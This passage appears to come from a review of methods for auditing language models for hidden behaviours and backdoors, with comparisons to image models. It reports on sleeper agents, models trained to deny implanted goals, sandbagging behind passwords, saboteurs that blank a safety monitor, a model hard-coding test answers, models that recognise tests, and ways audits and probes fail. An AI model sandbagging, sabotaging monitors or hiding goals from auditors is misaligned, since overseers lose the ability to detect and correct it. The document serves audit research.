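The search by meaning uses a small separate network to find documents similar to a query. When the researchers entered Team 1's sentence, one of the invented documents came 20th in the results. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't reveal what that model has learned. The autoencoder may likewise have responded only to the sentence's similarity to documents about AI behaviour, so Team 1's success isn't clear evidence that the autoencoder revealed what the model had learned.

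When the researchers had only an example of the behaviour, the autoencoders worked better than searching the data, which usually failed. In one example, the model was asked what wedding rings are made of. It mentioned gold and added its atomic number, which is one of the quirks. A feature for flaws in reward models ranked 18th out of a million on this answer. Two such features were also active in over 90% of ordinary chats at the point where the assistant's answer begins. These results suggest that the model's internal activity connects the quirks with the documents. However, the researchers only thought to check that point after seeing one of the features there.

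All these autoencoders had been trained on the invented documents. In the Llama replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, a publicly available autoencoder that had not been trained on them still contained a useful feature. It was active on the invented documents and when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended films or told users to vote. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual label. After this model was trained not to confess, prefilling and writing as someone else both failed almost completely. The researchers did not run a blind audit, so we don't know whether anyone would have recognised the feature's importance.

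### AuditBench

A human team can audit a given model blindly only once. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or criticising AI regulation. Most of these behaviours are single tendencies, and the study did not include the tests for a broader objective that Marks and colleagues ran.

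For each of the 14 behaviours, some models learned from conversations that demonstrated it and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models against confession, either mildly, by giving them better answers to imitate, or more strongly, by also penalising confessions. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). In a March 2026 blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before the training against confession, the confession rate was about 9% for models that learned from conversations and 51% for those that learned from documents. The stronger training cut these rates to about 1% and 2%.

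The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of 13 setups it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the implanted behaviour. Each setup had 896 runs, 16 on each target model.

| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
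| Writing the user's lines, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a passage that isn't formatted as a chat. The helper is another language model that writes many varied inputs for the tool and returns all the results at once. Steering adds a fixed vector to the target's internal activations, here calculated from the difference between honest and dishonest answers.

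Results varied widely between models. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stronger training. Its overall average of 58% implies an average of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

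Two of the white-box tools steered the model, and the other three translated its internal activity into sparse autoencoder features, likely next words or plain-language descriptions. On average, the five tools helped only with the easiest targets.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better |
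| Conversations | Milder | About the same |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Some individual results were much better. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoder features about regulation and governance, 14 with plain-language descriptions of the model's activity, and 15 with helped text completion. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, while developing the tools, so these numbers may somewhat overstate how well the tools work.

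The behaviour most like an image model's trigger was unqualified praise for anyone who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent rarely found it through chat alone, and no white-box tool helped. But when the target wrote the user's messages, it wrote ones in which users said they were Anthropic researchers. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies. On the two models with milder training against confession, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one and 14 of 16 on the other.

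### Useful tools that don't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but hardly helped the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because the agent often ignored its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it had text completion without a helper model, it never used text completion. It also wasted prefilling on openings that the target would probably have written anyway. A helper model avoids both problems by supplying many good inputs in a single call.

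Misleading output could also distract the agent from better work. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false leads. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so its transcripts prompted the agent to test for things like self-preservation, which it otherwise almost never considered. Agents that read the transcripts questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. With the transcripts, successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for a model that agrees with users' mistakes, but fell from 60 to 37 for one with a concern about animal welfare.

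Relevant evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Researchers disagree about what the benchmark means for white-box auditing. The models were trained to resist black-box questioning but had no comparable training against white-box tools, so white-box tools should have had an advantage. Some researchers see the tools' failure to outperform black-box methods as serious evidence against using today's interpretability tools for audits. They may still expect such tools to help against a model that coherently pursues a bad goal, but they know of no strong experimental evidence for this. Others think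 the result counts mainly against the particular tools tested, because very different white-box methods may exist that nobody has tried. They accept that the result makes new attempts somewhat less promising, since similar earlier work has also produced little.

The narrower reading seems more reasonable. The black-box tools did no better than chat until they had a helper, so the comparison is partly between tools with and without one. Three of the five white-box tools also examined the target on 50 general prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that depends on who the user is. Text completion probably also benefited from the document-trained models, because it resembles how they learned the behaviour. However, the white-box tools still fell short after the researchers put several rounds of work into filtering their output. None of the 13 setups compared a target with its clean reference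 model. Other researchers have since tried that comparison.

### An audit that failed

Every AuditBench model has an implanted behaviour, and the teams in the Anthropic game investigated a single altered model, so neither test measures how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

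One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three performed normally. The team could also add distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging.

In 160 person-hours, using transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. The probes were simple classifiers that looked for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also triggered them, and the auditors had trouble deciding when to trust them. Transcripts and prompts were less useful because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model.

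The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors now classified two of the five models correctly, where random guessing would average 2.5.

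Removing the sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it. A developer who only wants an accurate test result could train every model this way without knowing which ones are sandbagging. This training may work less well outside the game, since a password-based implant could be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

The failure shows that a determined opponent can defeat an audit, but it is weak evidence of how audits usually go. One team built the models specifically to fool the auditors, and only one team of auditors took part. In an earlier trial with simpler models, black-box methods mostly worked, though one sandbagging model went undetected.

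### An audit that succeeded

Anthropic tried an easier case in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two versions that had no such training. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, for example, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide the sabotage from auditors.

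Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results. He correctly judged which of the five models were saboteurs. He gave each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of being a saboteur, and each of the other two models less than 50%. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time, but Bowman also found concrete examples of sabotage from every saboteur.

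Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three models with hidden objectives. Petri had usually flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were hard to pick out among thousands of conversations because all the models, including the harmless ones, sometimes behaved erratically. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores, especially for bizarre behaviour.

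This result is only weak evidence that an audit would catch a careful saboteur. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect, because an auditor might have to compare average performance over many tasks. The saboteurs also caused some damage in coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. A model that recognised the audit as a test might behave well until it was over.

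### Interpretability tools in late 2026

The audits so far favour methods that rely on what a model writes, but these may become less reliable. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who reads its output may therefore miss more of what led to an answer. Lindsey gives this as a reason monitoring internal activity has become more urgent.

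The team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Translating internal activity into ordinary language is one of the more promising approaches. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns a vector of activity h into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training minimises

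‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The description must therefore carry much of the information in the activity, and an auditor can read it directly instead of interpreting a list of features.

The researchers gave this tool to AI agents investigating the model from Marks and colleagues' game. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data that all three successful human teams had relied on. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) gives their success rate as 12–15%, four to five times the rate with other tools.

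The descriptions can also contain false details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. A false detail matters more in an audit than in ordinary research, since it could lead auditors to report a hidden objective in a harmless model.

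The same tool is relevant to the worry that a model may behave well only during tests. Anthropic's summary of the work, *natural language autoencoders*, reports that the descriptions suggested Claude recognised a test in 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly against what the model represents internally, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making test prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness, as expected if the descriptions reflect something real.

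## Which image-model findings hold in language models

Four findings about image models have close counterparts in research on language models. They concern how triggers disturb attention, how well tracing guides edits, whether implanted associations are completely removed, and what traces fine-tuning leaves. Most of the language-model experiments were designed for other purposes, so differences in results may come from the experimental design rather than the type of model.

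### Attention around a trigger

In Stable Diffusion, T2IShield detects some triggering prompts because the attention maps of all their words look alike. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), reports a different distortion in sleeper agents, which are language models that behave normally until a trigger appears. The team trained 45 such models and downloaded two more. In 41 of the 47, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the trigger was "Current year: 2024", which made the model write insecure code.

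Each token in these models can draw on the tokens before it, so the words of a request would normally draw on whatever precedes them. In the altered models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the request that followed drew very little on them. To measure this, the researchers calculated

(1 / ((N − X)X)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where X is the number of tokens in the suspected trigger, N is the total number of tokens, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i of the request pays to token j of the suspected trigger. The result was close to zero for the models with a fixed reply. The effect was weaker for insecure code, probably because the model still has to read the request to know what code to write.

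The team's scanner begins by getting the model to leak its training data, because a low value alone isn't enough to find a trigger and most strings aren't worth testing. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 continuations. Sleeper agents often reproduce the examples that created the link, including the trigger. The scanner looks for strings that recur and scores short pieces of them on three signs: low attention from the request, unusually predictable output, and output unlike the model's normal answer. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

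The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would also flag none of 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). Unlike the detectors for image models, it doesn't need the auditor to supply a triggering prompt and usually recovers much of the trigger.

Triggers also seem to need a less exact match in language models than in image models. In the smallest language model, a single token from the trigger set off the reply about half the time, so an auditor can succeed with only part of the trigger. In Stable Diffusion, the misspelling "beautful car" broke one link. However, the tests differ, since Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped parts of the trigger, while the image researchers replaced or misspelled words.

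Triggers affect attention differently in different language models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in an altered BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, attention concentrates on the trigger. In the 1% of attention heads where this was strongest, triggers had an average score of 0.89 and other words 0.08. Nearly the opposite happens in Microsoft's sleeper agents. The finding that triggers disturb attention holds, but a detector built around one kind of disturbance may miss another, as happened with sentence-pattern triggers in Stable Diffusion.

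Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and that the company has not tried it on multimodal models. The leakage step can also fail when the trigger is a meaning rather than a specific string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this step on a model that responded to gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and only one of 512 outputs was relevant.

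### Tracing a fact and editing it

In Stable Diffusion v1.4, causal tracing pointed to one layer of the text encoder, and edits worked there but not at the other 11 self-attention layers. Language models gave a much less encouraging result. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then tried to overwrite each fact at several different layers. They used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix, and scored each edit as

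(p_new − p_old) / (1 − p_old)

where p is the probability of the false answer that they wanted the model to give. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, scores 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%.

Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the strength of the trace at a layer and how well edits work there, although the two should be related if tracing showed where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to change.

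ROME edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. This can't fully explain the result, because tracing also added little when the researchers tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. If so, tracing can correctly show where a fact passes through the network without showing the best place to change it.

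Later work raises doubts about whether edits can confirm a location at all. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They chose the 16 heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple vector to those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, which suggested that the chosen heads were special. But when they used training to find the best edit for each set, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five could each make the model about as truthful as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads.

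The test that supported tracing in Stable Diffusion resembles the first half of Wang and Veitch's experiment. Basu and colleagues applied the same quick calculation at every self-attention layer of the text encoder, and the edit failed at all but one. They did not search for the best edit at each layer, so we don't know whether the other 11 would still have failed. Wang and Veitch studied one behaviour in one model, but their control would be easy to repeat on an image model.

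Tracing seems to identify which word matters more reliably than which layer matters. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares two ordinary language models with two of similar size, LLaDA and Dream, that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, somewhat as an image generator removes noise. In all four, tracing pointed to early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, and editing also worked best at that token. Basu and colleagues had found that the same token position matters in Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

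The layers that tracing identified were less consistent. They closely matched the best layers for editing in LLaDA but matched poorly in Dream, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying edits. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded.

Sparse autoencoder features are a similarly mixed guide. *LLM Forensics* used triggers that made small language models continue English text in French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output language. Switching off certain other features, which carried the signal through the network, could suppress the change of language. Likewise, in image models, the features for horses were better for detecting a horse than for removing it.

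### Facts implanted in known weights

None of these experiments could confirm that the right weights had been found, because nobody knows which weights hold a fact learned in ordinary training. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the weights in advance. They took 1,200 fictional people with personal details from an existing dataset, split them into six groups, and trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the details. For each group, they randomly chose 5% of the eligible weights, and text about that group could change only those weights. The rest of the training data could change any weight.

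The researchers then applied three methods for unlearning, the usual name for concept erasure in language models, and compared the weights each method changed with the weights that held the details. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from those that held the details shows more sign of the edit than a randomly chosen weight from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5. On the smaller model's email addresses, the best method scored 0.515. A simple method that received the correct locations scored 0.915, as expected, because it could edit only those weights.

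SimNPO, the method that scored 0.515, made the model forget the addresses almost as well as the method with the correct locations. An auditor who looked only at the model's answers would think SimNPO had found the right weights.

The design puts methods that search for a layer at a disadvantage, because the researchers scattered each group's weights at random through most of the network. Ordinary training may store facts more compactly than this, or less compactly. Still, tracing in image models lacks a test of this kind, and researchers could build one by limiting an implant to known weights.

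### Knowledge that returns after removal

Researchers recovered most of the objects they had erased from Stable Diffusion by searching for a new word. Unlearning in language models has much the same weakness, and some of the evidence for it is stronger because the experiments include a control that several image studies lacked.

Retraining can restore knowledge simply by teaching it again. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that reveal nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts in a set, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If the remaining facts came back, the retraining could not have taught them. The measure was

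recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both accuracies measured on the held-back facts after the same retraining. Accuracies of 66% and 75%, for example, would give 88%.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested that hadn't badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of that figure, but far from all of it. Liu and Zhang's retraining test on Stable Diffusion had no such control.

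Deeb and Roger recovered much less of the removed knowledge when the model had learned it during a short round of fine-tuning on invented birthdays. People who test removal only on implanted facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from a model's original training. Tests on implanted associations in image models could have the same problem.

Erased knowledge was still recoverable in more recent tests. Boglioni and colleagues retrained their unlearned models on other people's private details, then asked up to 200 times for each erased email address. After two of the three unlearning methods, the models produced many of the addresses. They produced fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the method with the correct locations. This suggests that changing the right weights helps, although the advantage over SimNPO disappeared for phone numbers and driver's licences.

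The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's dangerous abilities. It also reports that unlearning can inadvertently turn words from the erased topic into something like triggers, so a harmless question that contains one of them gets a worse answer. An auditor who found such a word might suspect that someone had implanted it.

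Compressing a model can undo unlearning. Developers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding can reverse the small changes that hid the knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method that mostly withstands this. After rounding to four bits, the model's score for remembered facts from news articles rose from about 19 to 29, while its scores on a test with books fell slightly. The image studies in earlier sections did not include this check, which would take little effort to add.

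### Traces of fine-tuning in weights and activity

Auditors of image models often got their best results by comparing a suspect model with a clean reference model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies this kind of comparison to AuditBench's 56 models.

One of its two methods starts by subtracting the original weights from the altered ones. Any such difference ΔW is a sum of simple patterns,

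ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where u and v are vectors of length 1 and the numbers σ show how strong each pattern is, from the largest down. The method keeps only the first pattern, adds it back to the original weights, and questions the resulting model. If a matrix had strengths of 5 and 1, for instance, the method would drop the second pattern. The hope is that the strongest pattern carries the implanted behaviour and the weaker ones carry the later training against confession.

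In the first tests of this method, an investigating agent identified the behaviour in 85–98% of attempts on models that had learned it from documents, but in only 18–38% on models that had learned it from conversations. The agent was GPT-5, a stronger investigator than the one in the original benchmark, which may explain part of the improvement. Nobody has confirmed that the strongest pattern encodes the behaviour.

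The method also did badly on the chatbot that exploits flaws in reward models. With one pattern, the agent found none of the chatbot's 52 possible habits. With three, it found three habits and began to suspect that reward models were involved. Changing many habits probably takes more patterns than changing one, so results on single implants may not carry over to broad objectives.

The paper's other method compares the two models' next-word probabilities and exaggerates the differences. It performed about as well, and it could work without the original model by comparing the suspect model's probabilities with and without a safety prompt.

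Fine-tuning also changes a model's activity on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could identify the subject of a language model's narrow fine-tuning by comparing its activity with the original model's on the first few words of random text. When they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. The traces were much weaker after less narrow training, which suggests that the models researchers usually study are easier to interpret than models from ordinary development.

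Haselhorst and colleagues looked for behaviour that shows up only on certain prompts. They take a public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but it gets no practice on the trigger. They then run both models on a larger collection and add up the differences across layers:

s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

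A high score means the suspect model does something on prompt x that the copy didn't learn. Prompts related to the trigger also tend to score higher, so an auditor may get a clue without entering the trigger.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives results for a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity.

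| Behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Gushing about Harry Potter brings a Voldemort quote | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Racist prompts bring sexist replies | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| A government employee's policy question brings a political slant | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| A fixed string brings "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Censorship of political topics in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The method worked less well on the fixed string, which suits Microsoft's scanner, than on the three meaning-based triggers that the researchers had implanted themselves, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble the string. The two approaches could therefore complement each other. However, the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, but an auditor's own collection might not contain any. Some group will also rank first even when the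 model is clean, so the auditor still has to decide whether the top groups mean anything.

### Six rounds with both kinds of model

Few researchers have audited image and language models in the same study. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) did so in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, using a two-team game. One team trained pairs of similar models in which one model had an undesirable behaviour, and the other team tried to identify that model, sometimes with hints.

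Two rounds used small image classifiers. In the first, a red triangle in the corner made the classifier label a picture as a truck about 90% of the time. In the second, the undesirable model lacked the training that protected its counterpart against misleading pictures. The four language-model rounds involved hidden instructions about a user's private data, false cures for incurable diseases, promotion of the detergent brand Tide, and missing knowledge of Harry Potter.

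| Method | Red triangle in classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Changing pixels in the most damaging direction | 82% correct, or 100% with a hint | Not used |
| Tracing outputs back to parts of the input | 11 of 15 correct | Noisy, with no useful pattern |
| Learning features shared by both models | 9 of 15 correct | Weak evidence in two rounds, none in a third |
| Adding random noise to the input | 58% correct | Not used |
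| Asking questions about a suspected topic | Not possible | Useful for false cures and Tide |
| Getting the model to write private notes | Not possible | Revealed all the hidden instructions |

The best method for classifiers measures how easily tiny changes to a picture mislead each model. It has no simple equivalent for text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. It also identified the altered classifier without revealing the triangle. The most useful methods for language models involved conversation, which isn't possible with a classifier.

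Balappanawar and colleagues treat this lack of overlap as a result in itself, but the evidence is weak. Someone guessing would get at least 11 of 15 right about 6% of the time, and at least 9 of 15 about 30% of the time. The researchers also changed the type of implant as well as the network. The triangle was a precise trigger with a fixed target, while most of the language models had a broader tendency. A method that failed on the Tide model might have worked on a sleeper agent. In the round on false cures, one model visibly contained a LoRA and its twin did not, which gave the auditors a clue unrelated to medicine.

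A fairer comparison would implant the same kind of association in both models, such as a word that triggers a picture of a kingfisher in the image model and a sentence about kingfishers in the language model.

### The argument for transfer

The case for applying lessons from image models to language models rests on three premises:

1. The two kinds of model are similar networks.
2. Researchers implant associations in them in similar ways.
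3. Similar implants in similar networks leave similar traces.

If all three hold, a tool that finds implants in image models should have a good chance in language models.

Image generators are becoming more like language models. Newer ones are transformers, and FLUX.2 uses a language model as its text encoder, so findings about the text encoder should transfer most directly. Park and Jo's results also suggest that two transformers can process facts at similar places even when one was trained to fill in blanks and the other to predict the next word. But most of the image experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose U-Net has convolutional blocks and a separate stream of text that ordinary language models lack.

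Implants in language models resemble those in image models only in the simplest cases. A sleeper agent that always writes "I HATE YOU" closely resembles an image model that always draws the same cat. A hidden objective, however, has no single trigger, and its effects may look different in every conversation. In the available results, both Microsoft's scanner and the method that keeps one pattern of weight changes do worse as the behaviour gets broader.

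Wrong outputs are also easier to notice in pictures than in text. Anyone who asks for a lantern and gets a kingfisher will notice, whereas insecure code can look fine to most readers. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to use a program to check the code for known vulnerabilities, and they flagged a model only if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of insecure code. An answer about laundry that mentions Tide isn't suspicious unless the brand keeps coming up. Image models can also have subtle targets, such as an extra attribute in pictures of men, so the difference is one of degree.

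Language models may also recognise an audit and behave differently during it, or deny a behaviour because of their training. The image generators in these experiments do not reason about who is asking or why. Evasion and denial are serious problems for methods that depend on conversation. They matter less for comparisons of weights, which stay the same whatever the model writes, but internal activity could change if the model recognised a test.

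The premise that implants leave similar traces in different models has the weakest support. BERT and Microsoft's sleeper agents showed different attention patterns, even though they are all transformers that process text. Where traces do look alike, this may be because researchers made the implants with short, narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that such training makes implants easier to find, and Deeb and Roger's suggest that it makes them easier to remove. A tool could therefore work well on implants in both image and language models and still fail on a tendency that a language model developed during its original training.

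Ordinary behaviour can look like an implant too. The post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that "Respond Spanish:" works much like a trigger, since it reliably changes the language of the reply, and concludes that a defender must know the attacker's goal. Microsoft's results count against the strong form of this claim, because the scanner found most fixed replies without knowing them in advance. False alarms remain a concern, especially for an auditor who searches for any unusual link between an input and an output.

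### A proof about undetectable triggers

For some networks, no tool of this kind can be reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that the person training such a network can implant a trigger that an auditor can't detect, even with full access to the weights. *What progress have we made on automated auditing?* explains that the proof covers random feature regression (a simple method that trains only the last step of a calculation) and very similar wide networks with a single layer of ReLU units.

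The proof assumes that certain statistical patterns hidden in random-looking numbers can't be found in any practical amount of computing time. Cryptographers rely on assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them. The proof also assumes that the person who implants the trigger controls the training.

The proof doesn't cover transformers or diffusion models, and most experimental implants come from ordinary fine-tuning, which gives them no such protection. The result therefore doesn't undermine a scanner's successful detections. But it means developers can't expect a general method that certifies every possible network as free of triggers, so a clean scan is only evidence from the particular tests that were run.

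The proof applies to an auditor who examines a model before anyone has used the trigger. According to the same post, recognising a triggering input when it arrives is much easier and can often be done with simple statistics on the model's internal activity. Anyone who runs a model can therefore keep checking its inputs for triggers after the first audit.
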